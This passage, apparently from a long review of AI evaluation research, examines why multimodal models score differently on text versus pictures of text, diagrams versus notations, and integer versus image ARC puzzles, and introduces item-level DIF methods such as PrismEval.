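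The problem also affects text. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of the problems as text, where its responses averaged 115 characters, and 73.2% from a picture that asked it to think step by step. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 19.5% with text here but 84.4% on REST's similar text problems. These models' text scores were far below what they could do, so the difference between text and picture mostly shows how each model interpreted a prompt that didn't specify how much working to show. The step-by-step request helped a great deal, but a fair estimate of the remaining gap would need the same request in the text version.

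REST included its request in every version, and the gap between text and pictures on GSM-Symbolic was small for most of the better models. With pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 0.6 points lower and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5 points lower, while InternVL3-14B scored 1.8 points higher. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 79.4% with text to 50.5% with pictures. According to the supplement to *Same Content, Different Answers*, the commercial models ran with their separate reasoning phase switched off or, for GPT-5-mini, set to its minimum, so these results do not show how they would do with a full reasoning phase.

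Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 errors, with GPT-5.2 proposing categories and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors on text and 16.7% on pictures, while the shares of factual and logical errors hardly changed. This pattern is what we might expect if models skipped the working on pictures. However, the increase in calculation errors was no longer significant when the researchers compared errors within the same model and benchmark, so the overall shift may partly reflect which models and benchmarks supplied the errors.

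The strongest evidence comes from a training experiment in which researchers collected the models' own correct solutions to text problems, paired each solution with a picture of its problem, and fine-tuned the models to produce the solution from the picture. They changed only the language part of each model, leaving the image encoder as it was. After about two hours of training on one graphics processor, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K pictures rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, compared with 94.1% on text.

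Training on GSM8K also raised InternVL3-8B's score on MMLU pictures from 33.9% to 68.0%. Its MMLU text score rose from 59.8% to 75.2%, although it was trained only on pictures of mathematics problems, and its text answers grew from 5 words to 120. It evidently learned to write out its reasoning whatever the input, which again suggests that its earlier text score was too low.

The gap between text and picture scores can shrink mainly because the text score falls. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on MMLU, its gap on that benchmark shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5. Its text score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%, while its picture score rose only from 71.0% to 71.7%.

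In another experiment, the researchers froze the language part and trained only the image encoder, and Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 85.3% on GSM8K pictures. Changing either component can close most of the gap, so a successful repair doesn't show which component was at fault. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not fully causal. The evidence is strong that Qwen3-VL-8B had the needed skills and did not use them on pictures, but weaker that the same thing explains the gap in every model. Whether a gap that brief training can remove was ever a lack of ability depends partly on how one defines ability.

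### Fonts and small print

The two studies found font effects of very different sizes. In an extension called REST+, van Sprang and colleagues showed 1,085 MMLU questions in three fonts and three resolutions, plus a coloured version. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than 2 points between fonts, and the largest difference they mention was 5.3 points. Sun and colleagues compared a standard font with white-on-black print, a typewriter-style font and imitation handwriting, and found changes of up to 38 points. Of their 60 comparisons with the standard font, 38 were significant after a correction for the number of tests.

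Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy while REST measures consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because the REST+ font comparison also used accuracy. The studies differed in other ways that seem more important:

| | REST+ | *Reading, Not Thinking* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | MMLU only | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and HumanEval |
| Step-by-step request | Yes | No |
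| Questions the model misread | Left out | Included |
| Least ordinary font | A cursive font | Imitation handwriting |

If the prompt doesn't ask a model to show its working, a small change in the text's appearance might lead the model to give only an answer instead of a long solution, which could lower its score on mathematics problems by tens of points. This would explain large swings in scores even when the print is legible, though neither study tested it directly. In a check on the handwriting font, two models misread between 0.9% and 6.1% of words, and they were not significantly more likely to answer a question wrongly when they misread more of its words. But the check used only 50 questions for each model and benchmark, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. A single misread digit can also ruin a calculation while barely changing the share of misread words.

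Resolution had a clearer effect in REST+. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of the questions perfectly at the highest resolution and 57.4% at the lowest, which people could still read. Its answers also agreed less often across versions at the lowest resolution. InternVL3-14B's transcriptions were about equally accurate at every resolution. Most models did better with red or yellow print than with black.

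### Real pages can beat text

Most people who show a model a picture of text use a scan or a screenshot, not a question typeset for an experiment. In the main comparison by Sun and colleagues, all five models did better on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, with page images than with the extracted text. GPT-5.2 scored 77% with the images and 52% with the text. The researchers think models benefit from having seen many such documents in training.

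However, GPT-5.2 also scored about 71% when it was shown the extracted text as plain images. Roughly three quarters of its gain over the text version therefore did not depend on how the original pages looked. Something about the text version must have lowered the score, perhaps the way the model handled a whole paper as one long run of text. A higher score on pictures than on text does not by itself show that the model understands pictures better.

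On SQuAD, which asks about passages from Wikipedia, five of six models did worse with screenshots than with text. But the wording of the article in the screenshot did not always match the dataset passage used in the text version. When the researchers rendered the dataset passage as an image and gave the instruction as text, accuracy across seven models averaged 5.1 points higher than with the text version. The losses on screenshots may therefore come largely from mismatched content.

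### Is the problem reading after all?

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, attribute more of the gap between the two formats to perception. Two thirds of the benchmark's 1,500 questions come with a photograph or diagram, which stays the same when the question changes from text to a picture of text. Each question image is 800 pixels wide and uses one of four fonts and one of four font sizes. A model and human reviewers checked the images for errors. Changing the width or margins moved two models' scores by up to about 3 points but never removed the gap.

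Of more than 30 models, nearly all did worse with pictures of text, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Text | Picture of text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 80.3% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 79.6% | 75.5% | −4.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B-A28B | 71.9% | 58.2% | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% | −11.7 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% | −0.3 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% | −31.0 |

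Model size does not determine the loss, since a model with 7 billion parameters lost almost nothing and one with 241 billion lost nearly 14 points. Evaluators also couldn't predict the picture score by subtracting a fixed amount from the text score, because MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored well below GPT-5.2 on text but above it on pictures.

GPT-5.2 lost 13 points, from 83.2% to 70.2%, on the part of VISTA-Bench that draws on MMLU and has no illustrations, but it lost only 1.4 points on MMLU in *Reading, Not Thinking*. One likely reason for the difference is the print, since 57% of VISTA-Bench questions use the smallest font size, a handwriting-style font, or both. Differences in the choice of questions and the model's settings may also have contributed. GPT-5.2's loss of 12 points on pictures therefore reflects the typography as much as the model.

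The effect is clearest in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. The gap between its text and picture scores was 3.1 points overall, but 7.7 with the smallest print and 9.2 with the handwriting-style font. It was close to zero with larger or standard fonts. So hard-to-read print lowered scores even in a model that is unlikely to have skipped its reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also used a separate program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, to transcribe the pictures, then gave the transcripts to two models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with the original text, 52.3% with the picture and 56.0% with the transcript. InternVL3.5-8B scored 59.3%, 50.2% and 56.9%, respectively. The transcripts recovered a little over half of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B and about three quarters for InternVL3.5-8B.

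They take the remaining gap as a sign that text and pictures of text are not equivalent for the models, beyond any errors in reading. But a model that receives a transcript is working with text, as in the original. Apart from chance variation between runs, the remaining gap must come from differences between the transcript and the original, such as misread symbols or lost layout. The transcripts may have closed the rest of the gap because the outside program read the print better than the model could, or because the model reasoned more fully once it had text. The two-pass mode in *Reading, Not Thinking* separates these explanations better because the same model does the reading.

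Both explanations probably hold, in different conditions. Shortened reasoning can produce a large gap when the print is clear, the problem needs several steps and the prompt does not ask the model to show its working. When the print is small or unusual, models also misread the text, and more reasoning does not reliably correct those errors.

### Pictures of things in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) keeps the question as text but replaces some words with pictures of what they mean. For example, a photograph-like image of playing cards might replace "cards". The benchmark has 1,516 MMLU questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models scored lower on this version, by 4.2 to 47.4 points, with an average drop of 19.6 points.

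Two control experiments tested what caused the loss. The first restored the words and added blank white images. The accuracy of nine models stayed within 1 point of the text score, so the extra visual tokens had little effect. The second showed pictures of the printed words instead of the objects. Seven of the nine models lost only 0.4 to 7.0 points, so most of their loss with object pictures came from having to recognise the object and infer the intended word. The other two, the weak models InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, lost almost as much with printed words as with pictures of objects.

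Guessing the intended word from a picture is an additional task, and people also make mistakes at it. Two annotators chose the right concept from four options for 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. Someone who recognised each picture with 90% probability, with independent errors, would identify all the pictures in only about 62% of the questions. The true loss of information is probably smaller, because errors clustered in technical subjects and readers can often infer the word from the rest of the question. But part of the measured gap may well come from ambiguous pictures, and that part would be construct-irrelevant variance if the test is meant to measure knowledge.

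The size of the gaps also depended on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly both from the original text and from captions of the pictures. When they repeated the selection with GPT-5-mini, nine models kept the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's from 5.7 to 8.1.

Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and non-reasoning models lost 25.5. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step did not reliably help. It widened the gap by about 3 points for one version of Qwen3-VL and narrowed it by about the same amount for another. Hua and colleagues conclude that the advantage of reasoning models comes from their training. However, the comparison depends heavily on the scale. The last column of this table converts the published accuracies into logits.

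| Model | Text | Pictures for words | Loss in points | Loss in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 88.4% | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 92.6% | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, reasoning version | 88.9% | 78.0% | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 76.1% | 16.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, ordinary version | 70.7% | 52.3% | 18.4 | 0.8 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-4B has a much smaller gap than the ordinary version in percentage points, but the same gap in logits. Claude Opus 4.6 has one of the smallest gaps in points and the largest in this table in logits, because it made very few errors on text and almost five times as many on pictures. The conversion to logits is rough, since it uses average scores and ignores differences between questions, but it shows that much of the apparent advantage of reasoning models could come from scores close to 100%. Dividing each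 gap by the model's text score, as Hua and colleagues also did, does not correct for this ceiling.

A model's loss on one kind of picture may be a poor predictor of its loss on another. For eight models also tested on SEAM, a benchmark of chess, chemistry, music and graph notation, accuracies on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for pictures. But the correlation between the models' text-picture gaps on the two benchmarks was −0.03. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and each gap includes the measurement errors of two scores, which lowers the correlation. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model's modality gap carries over from test to test.

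The newest models in these four studies are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of the studies includes the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss on VISTA-Bench shows that a model can score nearly as well on pictures of text as on the text itself, even when the print is hard to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost 6.2 points on TokenSwap's pictures of things.

### Spoken questions

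Speech could change scores for similar reasons. A model has to recover the words from sound, and it may treat a spoken question as a request for a short, conversational reply. The Omni-R benchmark presents MMLU-Pro questions as text, images, video and audio. According to van Sprang and colleagues, its evaluation covered only closed models and did not check whether they could read the text in the images, so the results can't separate recognition failures from reasoning failures.

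A good comparison of spoken and written questions would use the better controls from the work on pictures. The evaluator would have each model transcribe the recordings, ask for the same amount of working in both versions, and test the model again on its own transcripts. The recordings would use several voices and accents, just as pictures of text can use several fonts. Questions that depend on a formula, a table or a choice among four long options would need particular care, because a listener, unlike a reader, can't look back at them. The test would partly measure whether a model can go back over a recording as easily as over text.

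## Do a diagram and its text notation test the same reasoning?

A screenshot of a question contains the same words as the text version, in the same order, so a model that reads it correctly then faces the same task. A diagram and its text notation are less alike. For example, chess players can record a position in FEN, a line of letters and digits in which "3p4" describes a row with three empty squares, a black pawn and four more empty squares. FEN contains everything that a picture of the board shows. But to see whether a rook attacks a piece further up its column, someone reading FEN has to count squares in several rows, while someone looking at the board can follow the column.

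A diagram and its text notation carry the same information but require different work to extract it, so neither is a neutral baseline. Most people would probably do worse on a chess puzzle written in FEN than on the same puzzle shown as a diagram, but nobody would conclude from this that they reason badly about chess. The transcription test from the previous section is also less useful here. Copying a screenshot into text only requires reading it, but converting a board into FEN replaces the work of interpreting a diagram with the work of interpreting notation.

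### Four subjects with two notations each

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, compared text and images in four subjects where experts already use both.

| Subject | Text | Image | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | FEN | Board | Choose the legal move |
| Chemistry | SMILES, a string of symbols for atoms and bonds | Structural diagram | Count the carbon atoms |
| Music | ABC notation, which writes notes as letters | Sheet music | Count the bars |
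| Graph theory | A table of 0s and 1s showing which points are connected | Points joined by lines | Count the paths between two points |

The benchmark has 16 tasks, four per subject, each with 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, for a total of 3,200. Tang and colleagues gave 21 models each question as text, as an image and as both together, always asking for step-by-step reasoning. The text and image versions differ slightly. For example, FEN records whether a player may still castle, which an image of the board does not show, but this affects very few questions.

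Overall, 18 of the 21 models did better with text than with images. The size of the difference depended heavily on the subject, as the results for two of the strongest models show.

| Subject | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 58.1% | 34.8% |
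| Graph theory | 79.1% | 68.4% | 97.4% | 39.4% |
| All | 80.4% | 63.2% | 82.7% | 57.8% |

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on text but fourth on images, behind GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from second on text to sixth on images. Whether it appears to improve on its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depends on the format. It scored 6.5 points higher than that model on text but 4.6 points lower on images.

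The change of ranking between GPT-5 and Opus comes entirely from graph theory, where Opus lost 58 points. Without that subject, the whole-benchmark result would reverse, with GPT-5 leading on text (80.9% to 77.7%) and Opus leading on images (63.9% to 61.6%). A general claim that one model is better "at images" would therefore depend on how many graph items the benchmark includes.

Text scores can also understate a model's ability. GPT-5 solved 79.1% of the graph items from the table alone and 99.9% when it also had the drawing. The table contained all the necessary information, since Opus solved 97.4% of the items from it. Tang and colleagues do not explain how the drawing helped, but GPT-5 can evidently reason about graphs better than its text score suggests.

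### Split notation and misread images

Tang and colleagues trace many errors on text to the way tokenizers split the notation. In SMILES, each "c" stands for a carbon atom in a ring, but tokenizers often combine several into a single token such as "ccc". Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted 7 carbon atoms in a molecule with 11 when given the SMILES string, but counted correctly when given the diagram. Chess notation has the same problem. The commas in a graph's table and the punctuation in ABC notation keep symbols apart, so tokenizers split them more sensibly.

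Tokenization explains some individual errors well, but it explains the pattern across subjects less well. Tokenizers split both SMILES and FEN badly, yet 13 of the 21 models did better with images in chess, while only 2 did in chemistry. Tang and colleagues tested the explanation by giving Qwen2.5-VL-72B chess positions with one token per piece. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the better splitting helped, but that the model's unfamiliarity with the new tokens offset the gain, since it had learned from the usual ones. A model trained from the start on the better tokens would be a fairer test.

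Errors on images often involved things that were not in the image. Gemma 3 12B counted four paths between two points of a graph instead of two, because it had added three nonexistent lines. Tang and colleagues found such additions especially where a boundary between the image encoder's patches fell close to a crossing of two lines.

Models may have scored poorly on sheet music simply because the notation was too small to read reliably. The images fit 24 to 48 bars into 600 by 600 pixels, and all 21 models scored between 22% and 41%, when guessing would give 25%. Tang and colleagues tested whether appearance mattered by changing the resolution and colours of chess boards and rotating molecules, and accuracy changed by at most 3.1 points. But they ran these tests only on Qwen2.5-VL models and did not vary the sheet music or the graphs, where the largest losses occurred.

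### How often would unrelated answers agree?

GPT-5 gave the same answer to the text and image versions of 62.7% of the items. To judge this figure, one needs to know how often two unrelated test-takers with the same scores would agree. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the calculation is:

- Both right: 0.804 × 0.632 = 0.508
- Both wrong, with the same option: 0.196 × 0.368 / 3 = 0.024
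- Expected agreement: 0.508 + 0.024 = 0.532, or about 53%

GPT-5's actual agreement between the two formats was 9.5 points higher than chance. The highest possible agreement was 82.8%, because GPT-5 was right on 80.4% of items in one format and 63.2% in the other, so its answers had to differ on at least 17.2% of items. The actual agreement was about a third of the way from chance to that maximum.

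Averaging over tasks can bias the 53% estimate of expected agreement. If some tasks are easy in both formats and others are hard in both, a model will often be right in both formats on the easy tasks, even if its text and image answers to individual items are unrelated within each task. With four answer options, the estimate is then too low by 4/3 of the covariance between the tasks' text and image accuracies.

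For GPT-5, calculating the expected agreement separately for each subject and then averaging gives 53.3%, almost the same as before. Chemistry was easy in both formats, which raises the average, but music was easy as text and very hard as images, which lowers it by about as much. For Claude Opus 4.1, the expected agreement rises from 50.2% to 52.2%, so its observed agreement of 57.5% is only 5.3 points above chance instead of 7.3. Differences between tasks within a subject could matter too. If two of a subject's four tasks were 15 points easier than its average in both formats and the other two were 15 points harder, the expected agreement for that subject would rise by 3 points.

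Plausible wrong options have a similar effect. Tang and colleagues deliberately included some, such as a path that would exist only if a one-way connection could be used in both directions. If all of GPT-5's errors fell on one such option per item, the expected agreement would be 58.0%. Some of the 9.5 points therefore probably come from shared plausible wrong options and shared easy tasks.

Tang and colleagues conclude that a model's answers agree across formats little more often than its accuracy alone would produce. Their baseline assumes that a model is equally accurate on text and images, which can overstate chance agreement. With GPT-5's average accuracy over all three conditions, 76.5%, their formula gives a chance agreement of 60.4%, which is 2.3 points below the actual agreement. GPT-5's answers to the two versions are therefore probably related, but not closely. Chance variation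 between runs is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because GPT-5 gave the same answer with the text alone and with text and image together on 87.6% of the items.

### Grid puzzles as numbers and as pictures

The coloured-grid puzzles in the earlier sections come from a real family of tests. François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure how well people and machines find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues published ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside".

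In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models all 480 puzzles, both as images and as grids of integers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The models had one attempt at each puzzle, with or without the option to run Python code. An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right.

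| Test-taker | Integers | Image | Integers, with Python | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73% | Not tested | Not tested |

The figure for people also refers to one attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports 91% for ConceptARC, but with three guesses allowed.

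Wrongly formatted answers did not cause the low image scores. When Beger and colleagues also accepted grids with formatting errors such as stray brackets or commas, no image score changed, though Claude's text score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, which put it ahead of Gemini. More reasoning did not help o3 with images either. It scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium effort. Python raised the 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use computer-vision software to read the colours. With that software doing part of the reading, the two scores measure different systems.

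### Which rule did the model find?

A correct grid doesn't show how a model arrived at it, so Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words and sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was instead to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. The codes are only labels, so their order means nothing in the puzzle, but the rule happened to fit every example. Beger and colleagues classed it as unintended, and it produced the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, which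 was also unintended but produced the right answer.

The integer version allows shortcuts, such as sorting by number, that are not available to people who see colours. In that version, o3 gave an intended rule for 72.7% of its correct grids, an unintended rule for 20.9% and an incorrect rule for 6.3%. People gave unintended or incorrect rules for about 7% of their correct grids.

The next table compares correct grids with intended rules for models with Python. The last column combines the published shares for correct and incorrect grids.

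| Model and format | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, integers | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, integers | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, integers | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, image | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, image | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates the intended ability on text and understates it on images. The figures for images support this for all three models. For example, o3 stated the intended rule on 27.6% of the puzzles it failed as images. Many of its failures came from details, such as the wrong grid size, an object one cell out of place or the wrong number for a colour. Such errors appeared in 49% of o3's image answers and 77% of Gemini's, and any one of them makes a grid wrong.

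On text, the conclusion holds for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude as a whole. Claude also used shortcuts, but it stated the intended rule on 30% of the puzzles it got wrong, so it stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced a correct grid. o3 leads Claude by more than 20 points in correct grids but has no lead in intended rules.

The measure also affects how much worse models appear to do with images than with text. When models are scored on intended rules instead of correct grids, the gap between formats shrinks from 46 points to 17 for o3 and from 55 to 23 for Gemini, but only from 48 to 43 for Claude. If the test is supposed to measure whether a model can find an abstract rule, most of o3's drop in correct grids reflects something else, while most of Claude's may reflect greater difficulty finding the rule from images.

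### How reliable are the stated rules?

Sorting the rules required human judgement. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on 84.8% on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70 (1 is perfect). For the main results, a second person checked each label and the team discussed unclear cases, which should have made the labels more reliable than one annotator's. But a few examples always fit more than one rule, so "intended" means the rule the designers had in mind, and an unintended rule is not an error of logic.

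Annotators can also accept a rule that captures the main idea, while a grid must be right in every cell. This difference in strictness could explain part of the advantage of rules over grids on images. Data from people would help test this, but the original experimenters collected no rules from participants whose grids were wrong. People's 73% may also understate how often they found the rule.

The comparison with people is also incomplete, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for 18.8% of people's correct grids. These rules were missing, unclear or irrelevant. If all of them had been unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26% instead of 7%, close to o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true difference could be considerably smaller than 20 points.

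A stated rule is also indirect evidence of how a model solved a puzzle. The grids matched the stated rules in more than 90% of the answers that Beger and colleagues checked. But the models had to write the rule before the grid, after hidden reasoning, so a match may only show that the grid followed from the stated rule. The rules also varied between runs. Across three runs on 48 puzzles, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles, although the overall share of rules in each class hardly changed. The results therefore support the claim that o3 finds the intended rule for about 57% of such puzzles better than they support claims about which puzzles it understands.

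Nobody gave the integer grids to people, who might have used the same numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that they are questioning the claim that high scores on integer grids show humanlike abstraction. This is fair, since an unintended rule counts against that claim whatever people would have done. But it doesn't show whether the shortcuts are typical of AI models or of anyone who has to work with a grid of numbers.

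### A picture in, numbers out

Even in the image condition, the models had to answer with a grid of integers, while people coloured cells in an editor. A model might see the picture correctly, find the rule and then fail to convert its answer into numbers. The results for individual concepts suggest that the size of the answer matters. With Python, o3 solved 53% of the image puzzles about counting, whose answers are often a single short row, but 20% of those about "above and below". When the puzzles were given as integers, it solved 80% of those about counting and 90% of those about "above and below". Each concept has only 30 puzzles, so these figures are rough.

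An older experiment, using models from 2023, suggests that the output format is not the whole explanation. Mitchell and colleagues gave 48 very simple ConceptARC puzzles to GPT-4 as text and to its vision version, GPT-4V, as images. They let GPT-4V describe the resulting grid in ordinary language because it could not reliably write grids as numbers or colour names. GPT-4V still solved only 23% to 25% of the puzzles, compared with 65% to 69% for GPT-4 on text and 95% for people.

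The choice of characters to represent the colours also affects scores. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its average over two runs fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. They suspect that GPT-5.2 had trained on ARC puzzles in the usual encoding and become too dependent on it. But the symbols also remove the numerical order that shortcuts rely on, and a tokenizer may split them less neatly than digits. A test with ten letters, or with the digits assigned to colours at random, would help separate these explanations.

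### Checking a rule without asking for it

A solver that has found a rule should be able to apply it more than once. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *ConceptARC at Scale* to avoid judging rules by hand. They wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. The best language model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

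If Qwen3.5-27B had had an independent 63.5% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). It did so more often than that, so its successes cluster by puzzle, as expected if it finds some rules and misses others. But in 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and some wrong. It may have found a rule that works only for certain grids, or found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. Either way, a benchmark with one test grid per puzzle would often give it credit for a rule that it can't apply consistently.

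Mondorf and colleagues checked all the puzzles by hand for ambiguity, and at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles, so unsolvable puzzles can't explain most of the failures. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar internal representations than puzzles about the same concept. This suggests that the model doesn't organise the puzzles mainly by the 16 concepts, although the researchers did not test whether it uses these representations to find its answers. The language models received only text grids, so the study can't show whether the same inconsistency appears with images.

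In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) instead tested the rule behind each of 400 ARC puzzles in five ways. A model had to write the rule as a program, recognise which examples follow it, create a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. Software could check the answers to all five tests. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all five on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores.

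Some of that drop comes simply from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 85% chance on each would pass all five only 44% of the time. Results also varied between runs of GPT-5.4, with two runs passing 185 and 188 puzzles but only 146 of the same ones. More importantly, models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written it correctly as a program. The ConceptARC study counted a correct statement of the rule as success, but a model that can state a rule may not be able to use it.

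### Finding the rule and applying it

In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) separated finding a rule from applying it by changing the format of only one step at a time. In one comparison, models found the rule from text or from images, then always applied it to text grids. In the other, they applied the rule found from images to either text or images.

| Model | Rule from text | Rule from images | Applied to text | Applied to images |
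|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Images seem to have helped models slightly in finding the rule but hurt them a great deal in applying it. The large loss fits the results on ConceptARC, where models often stated the intended rule but could not produce the grid. The small gain is less certain because it was only 3 points, or 12 puzzles on the 400-puzzle test that the scores imply, though it appeared in all three models. The models also saw the examples again as text when they applied the rule, so they had a chance to correct or ignore a bad rule. With no stated rule, o4-mini scored 42.3%, so even a useless rule might have lowered its score only slightly.

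Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that perception is the main obstacle. They had models describe each image separately before trying to find the rule, so that the descriptions could not contain clues from comparing images. GPT-4o's score on Mini-ARC, a set of small-grid puzzles, rose from 8% to 20%. On two other sets of picture puzzles, scores rose by 11 to 13 points.

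The researchers attributed nearly 90% of GPT-4o's failures on Mini-ARC without the descriptions to perception errors. But they assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so if GPT-4o misread a puzzle and would also have reasoned about it badly, only the perception error was counted. The descriptions seem to have exposed some of these hidden reasoning errors. In a sample of 50 puzzles, perception errors fell from 39 to 24 with the descriptions, while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. GPT-4o still failed four out of five puzzles, so better perception alone would probably not have been enough for this older model.

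Images can also be the easier format. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of a maze-like game from ARC-AGI-3, in which the player has to discover the rules by acting. When given each screen as a 64-by-64 grid of integers, the model used 200 to 300 moves without finishing. When given images instead, it finished in 12 to 24 moves, compared with about 10 for people. This was a single trial on one level, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The reversal makes sense, though, because finding the walls of a maze among 4,096 numbers takes far more work than finding them in a small puzzle grid, and the model only had to choose its next move, not write out a whole grid without an error.

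## What have item-by-item DIF studies of AI models found?

Few studies have tested AI models for DIF item by item, and most of those did not compare formats. One study compared prompt layouts and another compared languages, so the same models took different versions of the test. Others compared different test-takers, such as chatbots with students, or models from one family or developer with models from another. No published study seems to have tested for DIF between text and picture versions of the same items.

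### Prompt layouts as groups

PrismEval, the method closest to a DIF test of formats, comes from a University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* (2026). Its test-takers are five open models, and its groups are 6,005 prompt configurations from the DOVE dataset of Habba and colleagues. Each configuration is a particular combination of features such as separators, option labels and instruction wording.

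Ordinary DIF tests compare two groups at a time, and 6,005 configurations would give about 18 million pairs. PrismEval instead breaks down the difficulty of each item. In simplified form:

difficulty of item i in configuration s = b_i + effects of the features in s + u_is

The last term, u, is a random item effect that covers whatever the separate features don't explain. Suppose that Greek option labels normally add 0.2 logits of difficulty and a dash as separator adds 0.1. An item that becomes 1.1 logits harder when a prompt has both would have a u of 0.8. The method treats an item's u values as random draws around zero and estimates how widely they spread. The wider the spread, the more the item's difficulty shifts in ways the features don't predict. The estimation is also regularized, which in models of this kind pulls small spreads towards zero and so reduces false alarms.

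Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive than others. Only a small set of items had large item-specific shifts, which the thesis attributes to ambiguity in the items. Presumably, when a question has two possible readings, changing its layout can change which one the model answers. For the remaining items, an evaluator could predict much of the effect of a new layout from the layout's features, without studying each item separately.

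Simulations in the thesis show that PrismEval recovers the true values when there are enough prompt configurations. But adding prompts, like repeating runs, gives almost no information about how another model would react. The five models are also small, and larger ones have generally been less sensitive to layout.

### The same questions in other languages

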